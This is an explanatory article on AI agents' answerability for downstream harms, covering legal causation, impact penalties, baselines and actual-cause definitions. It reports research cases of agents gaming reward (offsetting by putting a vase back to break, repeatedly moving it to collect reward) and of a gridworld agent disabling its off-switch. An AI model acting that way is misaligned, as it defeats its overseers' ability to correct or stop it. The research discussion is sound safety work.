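# Which downstream consequences an AI agent should be held answerable for

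## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as ordering supplies, changing a program, sending messages or advising staff. Some of its actions lead to harm, often much later and through other events and other people's decisions. Which of those harms should count against the agent is a question in AI safety, where designers try to train agents not to cause damage, and in law, where judges have to decide how far one person's responsibility for another's loss extends. Philosophers study the same question, mostly about humans, under the name of moral responsibility.

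The question is hard because an act's consequences can continue indefinitely. A textbook in Open Casebook, a free library of American law-school texts, illustrates this with a science-fiction story in which stepping on a mouse in prehistory may undo the Pyramids, Queen Elizabeth and the United States. Nobody could sensibly hold a person answerable for all of that. But a rule that held people answerable only for their immediate hand movements would excuse an arsonist, who only strikes a match. Someone has to draw a line between these extremes. That could be the designer who writes a penalty, the court that hears a claim, or the agent itself while it decides what to do, and they may have good reasons to draw it in different places.

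### Four senses of "responsible"

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean that someone caused an outcome, that they have to answer for it, that they are to blame for it, or that they must pay for it. One of these can easily be true without another. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines a running child who knocks a visitor into a Ming vase. The visitor's stumble helped to break the vase, but the visitor is not to blame. Ignorance can also excuse someone, as lack of control does here. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person causes an explosion by flipping a switch but is excused because they had no reason to expect it.

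Being answerable lies between causing an outcome and being to blame for it. In Duff's example, a driver who runs into a parked car owes the owner an explanation, and can be criticised just for shrugging and leaving. The explanation may clear the driver if a small boy ran into the road, or if the steering failed in a well-maintained car. Swerving to miss a snail would probably not be a good enough reason. On Duff's account, answerability creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer removes. Liability therefore requires answerability, but an answerable person is not always liable.

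Duff uses "liable" to mean open to blame or to a criminal conviction. Lawyers who deal with accidents usually use it to mean open to an order to pay. Someone who did nothing wrong can be liable in this second sense, as when an employer has to pay for damage that one of its drivers carelessly caused.

Answering also requires someone to answer to. Leverick (2009), reviewing Duff's book in *R.A. Duff, 'Answering for Crime'*, calls it a simple but crucial point that the questions of who is responsible, for what and to whom come before any question of liability. Duff (2024), in *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility*, adds that whoever calls someone to account must have the authority to do so.

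Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of responsibility these words refer to. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three. Roughly, attributability concerns what an action shows about a person's character, answerability concerns the person's judgements about reasons, and accountability concerns their regard for other people. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, argues that answerability is the only kind. On Smith's view, to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. People are not responsible for their height, for example, because it makes no sense to demand that they justify it. Whether a person is also open to criticism for something they are responsible for depends on whether it breaks a moral norm. Shoemaker and Smith disagree about cases like that of a mother who cannot stop caring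 about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker holds that her care reflects on her even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that her history with her son does give her reasons, but concedes that there is no evident way to settle the disagreement.

Little of this dispute applies to the consequences of an AI agent's actions, except that Smith ties answerability to an agent's judgements about what counts as a reason, and it is an open question whether an AI system has such judgements. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, suggests a way to proceed without settling that question. He would identify the moral consequence at stake before asking what it requires, because one reaction may have conditions that another lacks. For example, resentment perhaps makes sense only towards a being with attitudes, but taking points off a score during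 training does not require the system to have any.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives a definition of responsibility that a machine could satisfy. A system is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the system believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. Beckers counts a system as in control whenever its action results from the correct operation of its program, which avoids the question of free will. Beckers treats blame as a stronger notion that also depends on how bad the outcome was, whether it was worse than the alternative it prevented, and what the agent stood to lose.

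We can say that an AI agent is answerable for an outcome if someone may properly call on it, or on the people behind it, to account for the outcome and bear a charge for it. Being one of the outcome's causes is not enough.

### Training, guidance and law

How an agent is held answerable depends on who is doing it. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. A designer who wants less collateral damage can reduce the reward when damage occurs. Some designers would subtract an impact measure, a number representing how much the agent has changed the world.

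A training penalty of this sort takes effect as soon as the program computes it, whatever the agent knew or intended. Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind. To convict someone of criminal damage in England, Duff explains, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the damage or realised that it might follow. The penalty also compensates no victim, because lowering an agent's reward moves no money to anyone. The law of torts, or civil wrongs, exists largely so that people can recover losses that others cause them, according to the University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law*.

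A training penalty can change behaviour. Moritz Schlick, an early twentieth-century philosopher, thought that the whole purpose of punishing people was to change their behaviour too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that asking who is responsible means asking whose motives must be influenced for punishment or reward to work. Critics object that this view could sometimes justify treating a person as blameworthy while knowing them to be innocent, if the results were good. This is a serious objection to a theory of punishment, but it has much less force against a training penalty, which condemns nobody. A designer can reasonably penalise an agent for a harm it had no way to anticipate, provided that the penalty teaches it to act better. The designer's practical worry is that a penalty in the wrong place will teach the agent to act worse.

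Developers also write guidance on how a model should weigh the effects of its actions, and they train the model to follow it. Under such guidance, the agent itself decides which effects count, before it acts and using only what it knows at that moment. Beckers's definition would suit this purpose, since Beckers suggests that a system could aim to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

Legal liability for harm caused by an AI agent falls on people and companies, such as the developer who built the agent, the deployer who put it to work, or the user who gave it instructions. The agent has no money of its own, so courts and legislatures have to decide which of these parties pays and who has to prove what. Duff describes a rule in British criminal law that may be useful here. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a prosecutor needs to prove only that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, and the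 shopkeeper can then escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Duff calls this strict answerability, as distinct from strict liability, under which even a blameless shopkeeper would be convicted. A legislature could likewise require the deployer of an AI agent to show that it took proper care, once someone had shown that the agent helped to cause the harm.

### Causal models and the but-for test

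All of this requires some way of telling what the agent caused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers in the English-speaking world divide causation in two. An act is a "cause in fact" if it contributed to the harm, and it is also a "proximate cause" if the connection is of a kind the law counts. The dominant test for cause in fact is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, uses the same test. Proximate cause has no equally precise definition. The encyclopedia lists the usual phrases (the cause must be direct, must not be remote, must not work by a freakish route, must threaten a harm the actor could foresee) and remarks that people often use them as synonyms, although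 the decided cases show that they are not.

Under the but-for test, a single event can have a great many causes. Open Casebook describes an American case in which a drunk driver ran a stop sign and hit another car. Her insurer refused to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision. Its lawyer argued that the cause might instead have been drink, inattention or speed, and that nobody really knew. The appeal court was not persuaded. Under the but-for test, the argument fails because one of these causes does not rule out the others. If the crash would not have happened without the drink, and also would not have happened without the failure to stop, then both caused it.

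Applying the test requires working out what would have happened in a situation that never arose, and that requires an account of how things depend on each other. A causal model describes these dependencies mathematically. It has a set of variables, each with its possible values. Most variables have an equation that gives their value in terms of other variables. The rest represent background conditions whose causes the model leaves out.

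An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and solves the other equations again, to work out what would have happened if the variable had been different. It changes only what lies downstream of the variable, whereas observing the variable at that value might also be a clue to what came earlier.

Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility* illustrates the procedure with a small example. Someone drops a plastic bottle near a river ($L=1$), a waste collector walks past without picking it up ($C=1$), and the bottle washes into the water ($E=1$). The equation is $E=\min(L,C)$, which means the bottle reaches the river only if both happen. Changing $L$ to 0 makes $E$ 0, and so does changing $C$ to 0 while $L$ stays at 1, so both the litterer and the collector pass the but-for test.

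The but-for test can fail when the equation is different. If two factories each dump enough waste to block a water intake, the equation uses a maximum instead of the minimum in the bottle's equation. Removing either factory alone makes no difference, so by the but-for test neither caused the blockage. More elaborate definitions of an actual cause exist largely to handle such cases.

### The cold-store case

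This invented case has the same structure as the bottle case but adds chance. A company stores medicine in a freezer and has told an AI agent to cut costs. The agent advises the night manager to silence the freezer alarm ($A=1$). The manager silences it ($M=1$) with probability 0.6 after such advice and 0.05 without it. The power fails ($W=1$) with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. If the alarm is silent and the power fails, stock worth 100,000 spoils ($S=1$); otherwise nothing does. Thus $S=\min(M,W)$.

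One can evaluate the advice before anyone knows how the night will go. Multiplying the probabilities gives these figures:

| | With the advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager silences the alarm | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Stock spoils | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Expected loss | 6,000 | 500 |

The advice raises the expected loss by 5,500.

Suppose the agent gave its advice, the manager silenced the alarm, the power failed and the medicine spoiled. The power would have failed anyway, so whether the medicine would have spoiled without the advice depends on whether the manager would have left the alarm on. Nobody can observe that directly, but one can assign it a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur.

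Imagine 1,000 nights on which the agent gives the advice. The manager silences the alarm on 600 of them. Without the advice the manager would have silenced it on about 50 of the 1,000. If those 50 nights all fall among the 600, then on the remaining 550 the advice made the difference, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.6-0.05}{0.6}\approx 0.92.$$

The ratio stays the same because the power fails on one night in ten in both groups. That leaves 60 nights of spoiled stock, 55 of them due to the advice.

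The 92% figure rests on two assumptions that the frequencies alone cannot establish. One is that there is no confounding, so nothing influences both whether the agent gives the advice and what the manager would do. For example, the agent might tend to give the advice on nights when the alarm has been going off for no reason. A manager tired of the noise might have silenced it without the advice. If the chance of that on those nights were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the probability of necessity would fall from 92% to 50%, and the added expected loss from 5,500 to 3,000. Giving or withholding the advice at random would remove this problem.

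The other assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the advice never makes the manager less likely to silence the alarm. This assumption places all 50 nights among the 600. It would fail if a manager might have silenced the alarm when left alone but leaves it on when a machine recommends silencing it. Some of the 50 nights would then lie outside the 600, and the advice would account for more than 550 of the 600. Without monotonicity, the true figure could be anywhere from 92% to 100% by Tian and Pearl's bounds. Randomising the advice does not help, because nobody can observe the same manager on the same night both with the advice and without it.

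Courts sometimes use a cruder version of this reasoning. In civil cases the claimant usually has to show that causation is more probable than not. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often accepted a relative risk above 2 as meeting this standard, which means the harm is more than twice as likely with the exposure as without it. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. In the cold store the relative risk is 0.06 divided by 0.005, or 12.

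Suppose that someone charges the agent about 92% of the loss (91,667) whenever stock spoils after its advice. Stock spoils on 6% of the nights when the agent gives this advice, so the average charge is 5,500 a night, which is the amount the advice adds to the expected loss. Charging the full 100,000 each time would raise the average to 6,000, and the agent would be paying for 500 of expected loss that would have arisen without the advice.

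The 92% figure is the probability that the agent's advice passes the but-for test, not the agent's share of responsibility. The manager's act passes with certainty, because the medicine would have survived if the alarm had been on. The power failure also passes with certainty, so ranking causes by necessity alone would place it above the agent, even though a power failure can't be held answerable.

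## Measuring an agent's impact against a baseline

The but-for test deals with one outcome at a time, so someone has to name the outcome first. The designer of an AI agent usually can't name every harm that matters. A robot that carries boxes across a room might break a vase, trip a visitor or block a fire exit, and any list of penalties would leave something out. Between 2017 and 2021, several researchers proposed replacing the list with a single penalty, based on how much the whole state of the world differed from what it would otherwise have been.

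Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had very powerful systems in mind. A system with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. If large changes to the world cost it enough reward, it would do better to filter the messages. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

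$$R(s_t)=R_{\text{spec}}(s_t)-\lambda\, d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline state is $b_t$, and $d$ is the distance between it and the actual state. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of distance.

The agent can still cause a side effect when the benefit exceeds the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that has to make an omelette with one that has to cross a room where a vase stands in the way. Suppose breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each count as one unit of distance and $\lambda$ is 10, so each carries a penalty of 10. If the omelette is worth 50, the agent still gains 40 by making it. If walking through the vase saves time worth 1, the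 agent would lose 9, so it goes round instead. A strict ban on irreversible changes would also have ruled out the omelette.

Choosing $\lambda$ is harder than this example suggests. The usual method, which Krakovna described in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that one step down might take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people might not notice this, because the agent may know about long-term effects that they can't foresee. The size of the task reward matters too. Armstrong and Levinstein cap it so that no gain can outweigh an unlimited penalty. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, similarly concludes that, in a small simulated world,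 a large enough fixed penalty can work if the agent's other rewards are bounded, but not if they can grow without limit.

### Measuring the distance

Counting every difference between two states would treat a moved chair like a burnt one. Krakovna and colleagues concentrate on what the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\rho(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

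where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps needed to get from $x$ to $y$ by following the plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss over all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t,b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\rho(b_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

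For each state $s$, one takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from where things actually stand. Gains count as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Neither route allowed this, because the agent always ended up on the other side of the box, so both received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because it makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable, and the agent learned to take the longer route.

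The formula gives all states equal weight, although people care about some far more than others. It also measures only which states the agent itself can reach. If the agent in the cold-store case can order new medicine, spoiling the stock removes few of its options, even if patients go without in the meantime. Naiff and Goel point out more generally that a powerful enough agent could change a great deal and still keep its options open. The exact calculation also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

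Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In *attainable utility preservation*, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which need not have anything to do with the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most total reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued $R_i$ from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward becomes

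$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the total change in how well the agent could do at the auxiliary goals. The denominator makes the result independent of the units the designer used for those goals.

This penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. If it hides in the factory, it will be better able to pursue almost any goal than if it were switched off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding. A penalty on all changes would, but it also discourages improvements.

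In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random and found that five were enough to prevent a side effect. They take this as support for the idea that actions that damage one goal tend to damage many others. But the method was sensitive to $\lambda$. Reaching the target square ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, which made the fraction equal to 1. With a task reward of 1, the agent would have received $1-\lambda$ for finishing, so with $\lambda$ above 1 it never finished.

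### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent is penalised for every later change, including the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a target square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state that contains it can be reached. Agents trained with this baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left it there, so the penalty had made behaviour worse. Krakovna calls this *interference*, and it is closely related to what others call clinginess.

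*Inaction from the start* compares the actual world with one in which the agent never did anything. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a literal version, in which the signal that turns the system on passes through an unstable gas and has a tiny chance of failing. The baseline is the world in which it fails. Later researchers mostly simulated an agent that does nothing at every step. The customer eats the sushi in this simulation too, so the real agent receives no penalty for it, and agents in the tests no longer interfered.

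This baseline caused a different problem when the object on the belt was a vase that would fall off the end and break. The agent received a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

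They avoided this problem with *stepwise inaction*, a baseline that Turner and colleagues also use. The baseline is what would have followed from the state just before the agent's latest action if the agent had skipped only that action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the new baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

In its plain form, stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is small. When the vase later falls and breaks, it would have done so even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline already includes the broken vase. Simulating the future from both the state after the agent's action and the state after inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on, fixes this. The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives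 in the second, and the measure penalizes the agent for that difference when it puts the vase on the belt.

The simulation can greatly change the penalty. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can disable its off-switch at either of two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives it 1 point for each step it stays on. With $\gamma=0.996$, staying on for good is worth 250 points and being off is worth 0. Without simulation, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 1 instead of 250, because an agent that does nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the second. When they trained an agent without simulation in a similar gridworld, it disabled the switch.

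All the tests in both papers used gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty, $\lambda$, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Their results show which baselines can work when $\lambda$ is well chosen, but a designer with a new task wouldn't have that score to help choose it.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent using the stepwise inaction baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

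### Delayed effects and undoing one's own work

Krakovna at first thought that stepwise inaction was the best choice, but changed her mind because of cases like the following, which she describes in the AXRP interview. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind may blow in and knock things over. With stepwise inaction and a simulated future, the agent is penalized for this damage when it opens the door. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent gets no credit for closing it and may even be penalized for the change.

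The cold-store case allows us to put numbers on this. Let the distance be the difference in expected loss, in either direction. Suppose that the manager has followed the agent's advice and silenced the alarm, and that the power is still on. The expected loss is now 10,000, because the power fails with probability 0.1 and the stock is worth 100,000. The agent could send a reminder that would certainly get the alarm switched back on, which would reduce the expected loss to zero. If the agent had never given any advice, the expected loss would have been 500. The penalties, with $\lambda=1$, are:

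| Baseline | Agent does nothing more | Agent sends the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | 9,500 | 500 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 10,000 |

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent has already incurred a penalty of 5,500 for the advice and would incur another for sending a reminder to correct it. Counting only increases in expected loss would remove the second penalty, but the agent would still gain nothing by sending the reminder. A baseline of inaction from the start gives it a strong reason to send the reminder.

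Krakovna describes a trade-off between handling delayed effects properly and not giving the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent that has set some harm in motion should be rewarded for stopping it. But a baseline that rewards the agent for closing the door also rewards it for putting the vase back on the belt, because both actions bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. The two actions differ because keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means to it.

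Krakovna prefers to use inaction from the start as the baseline and to rely on the task reward to protect the task's results. For example, a designer could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of giving a single reward for moving it. The single reward was also a poor choice because, in the first version of the test, the agent moved the vase on and off the belt to collect it repeatedly, until Krakovna changed the layout to make this impossible.

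Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, doubted that this would work for larger tasks. Someone who asks an AI system for a cancer cure wants people to live longer and do all the things that extra years allow, and nobody could write a reward for each of those. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult. Lindner and colleagues also object that a reward large enough to protect the finished task might lead the agent to ignore other damage that comes with it. They add that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

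They suggest using a causal model instead. If the task is to reach some goal state, whatever is downstream of that state in the model is a result of the task, and the agent should not undo it. The agent could still undo its other effects, such as the open door. This separates the two cases correctly, but someone has to supply the model, and the suggestion does not yet cover tasks without a goal state.

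Naiff and Goel think that an incentive to undo recent effects is often useful, but that undoing old ones can be harmful because other people have made decisions that depend on them. The do-nothing world also becomes a less relevant baseline the longer the agent works. A designer could restart the comparison whenever the agent completes part of its task, but Krakovna calls this ad hoc and considers the choice of baseline an open problem.

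### When every action changes the weather

Outside a gridworld, everything an agent does or fails to do has physical effects that spread, and chaotic systems such as the weather turn tiny differences into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for their approach. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. They think the choice of breakfast should still count as low impact, since many small things could have swung such a close election.

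Their solution is to compare probabilities instead of particular courses of events. Suppose that opening a window today determines whether it rains in Dhaka six weeks from now. An agent that can't forecast so far ahead will put the chance of rain at, say, 30% whether or not it opens the window. The difference is 0, so the agent receives no penalty. An agent with a perfect forecast knows that it will rain if the window is open and won't rain if the window is shut. The difference is then 1, the largest possible. If nearly every action has some effect of this kind, the better forecaster will receive the maximum penalty for nearly everything it does, and its best policy is to do nothing. Moral philosophers discuss a related argument about human beings.

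Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that an AI's limited powers of prediction make their approach easier. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the approach therefore gets harder to use as agents improve. Making the agent worse at forecasting would be a bad remedy, because it needs good forecasts to avoid real harm. Lowering $\lambda$ until the agent acts again doesn't solve the problem either, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather, and so becomes too weak to prevent the hurricane.

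Krakovna points out that if a designer exempted such "butterfly effects", an agent could use them on purpose. For example, it could serve apricots because it had worked out that this would swing the election. She suggests that an agent whose reasons people can understand might have less opportunity to do this, though she doesn't know whether that would work. She also says that nobody has a good definition of a butterfly effect.

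Another remedy is to describe the world less finely. Armstrong and Levinstein propose choosing millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities agree. With $X$ for the event that someone turns the AI on and $V_w$ for the list of values in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

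$$\max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The agent only estimates how its own existence changes the probabilities of the quantities, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that the agent couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of these quantities.

Coarse descriptions remove differences at the level of atoms, but chaos also affects large-scale quantities, including weather variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might develop its own, finer description. Even large-scale quantities that are natural choices in physics can give a badly misleading measure of impact. In an example that Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong, an AI works out that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in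 comparison.

So someone has to decide which quantities matter, and that depends on what people value. Krakovna would make the description as coarse as possible while keeping every difference people care about. Even a good description may not be enough if the penalty depends only on the size of a change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller has a reason to prefer a small amount of poison to a large amount of oxygen, and no choice of $\lambda$ corrects this. A value-laden measure would penalize the poison more, but the designer would then have to specify how bad each substance is, and impact measures were supposed to replace that kind of list. Krakovna says in the interview that a useful measure with no human values in it is probably impossible.

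Naiff and Goel reply that such a measure might still need less information about human values than a complete account of what people want would. Two people with opposite politics can agree that invading a country is a big change. A cautious designer can also count an act as high-impact if anyone would. These points are somewhat convincing for large changes, but less so for ordinary work. People may well agree that silencing a freezer alarm is a small change, and it matters only because of the medicine inside.

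### Where the work stands now

As far as Krakovna knew in 2021, SafeLife, another gridworld, was the most complex environment in which anyone had tested these penalties. Most agents now use language models and act through software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents through evaluation rather than training. *HarvestBench* (2026), for instance, tests whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) check databases after each run for irreversible effects outside the scope of the task.

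Some recent proposals still measure impact against inaction, usually using a description of the world that people have chosen. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a difference from doing nothing, but counts only differences in things that a contract names, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace its auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, and adjust $\lambda$ after each observed result.

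Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools into five classes by whether someone could undo their effects. Choosing a class takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI system's help, only 75 of the ratings matched, partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out the repair and who might already have seen the change. They also found a form of harmful offsetting. If a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original state but erased the colleague's work. Removing only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has people judge an agent's repairs partly by whether they cause new harm.

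Penalties for side effects can still reduce harm when someone specifies the harm in advance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours that the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors that the agents' changes had caused elsewhere worked better. With the more informative kind of report, the harmful share fell to 20.7% and the agents granted 87% of favours.

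## Formal tests for an actual cause

A penalty based on a baseline covers everything an agent changes, but after a particular harm, people usually want to know only which acts caused it. Engineers need to know this to decide what to fix, and courts need to know it to decide whom the victim can sue. Because the but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same harm, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many replacements. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the cycle of new definitions and counterexamples continues.

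### Where the but-for test fails

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. Most people would still say that her throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause produces the effect before a backup can.

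The test also fails in cases of *overdetermination*, where several causes each suffice for the outcome, like the two factories that blocked a water intake. Suppose that the manager of the cold store follows the agent's advice and silences the freezer alarm at the control panel. The same evening a technician, who knows nothing about this, unplugs the siren ($T=1$). Either act is enough to keep the alarm quiet. The power fails and the medicine spoils. The equation is now

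$$S=\min(\max(M,T),\,W).$$

If the manager had left the panel alone, the medicine would still have spoiled because of the technician, and if the technician had not acted, it would still have spoiled because of the manager. Neither act therefore passes the but-for test. The agent's advice doesn't pass either, and only the power failure does. A rule that relied on the but-for test would excuse two people for a loss that either could have caused alone.

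### Halpern's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplified it. The simplified version applies the but-for test while holding some of the other facts as they actually were.

Let $\varphi$ be the outcome and $\vec X=\vec x$ the supposed cause, which may be one event or several together. Given a causal model and its background conditions, $\vec X=\vec x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

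- AC1: $\vec X=\vec x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables $\vec F$ (possibly empty), with actual values $\vec f$, and there are alternative values $\vec x'$ for $\vec X$, such that $[\vec X\leftarrow\vec x',\ \vec F\leftarrow\vec f\,]\ \neg\varphi$.
- AC3: No smaller part of $\vec X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The square brackets in AC2 stand for an intervention, and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not happen. AC2 requires that changing the supposed cause, while holding some other variables at their actual values, would prevent the outcome. If no variables need to be held fixed, this is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. For example, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing does not also count as a cause.

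Applying this to the bottle requires a model with variables for whether Suzy and Billy throw ($ST$ and $BT$), whether each rock hits the intact bottle ($SH$ and $BH$), and whether the bottle shatters ($BS$). Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| | What happened | Suzy doesn't throw | Suzy doesn't throw, $BH$ frozen | Billy doesn't throw |
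|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ST$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $BT$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $SH$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $BH$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $BS$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle instead. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so we may freeze $BH$ at 0, and then the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. AC2 therefore holds. AC3 holds because her throw is a single event, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and the bottle still shatters whichever variables we freeze at their actual values.

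In the cold store, the manager's act satisfies AC1 but not AC2. Setting $M=0$ leaves the siren unplugged, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't save the medicine. The manager's and technician's acts together satisfy AC2, since with $M=0$ and $T=0$ the alarm works and the medicine survives. AC3 holds because neither act satisfies AC2 alone. The pair is therefore an actual cause, and Halpern calls each act *part of a cause*. If the manager would have left the alarm on without the advice, the advice and the technician's act form another such pair. The power failure is a cause by itself.

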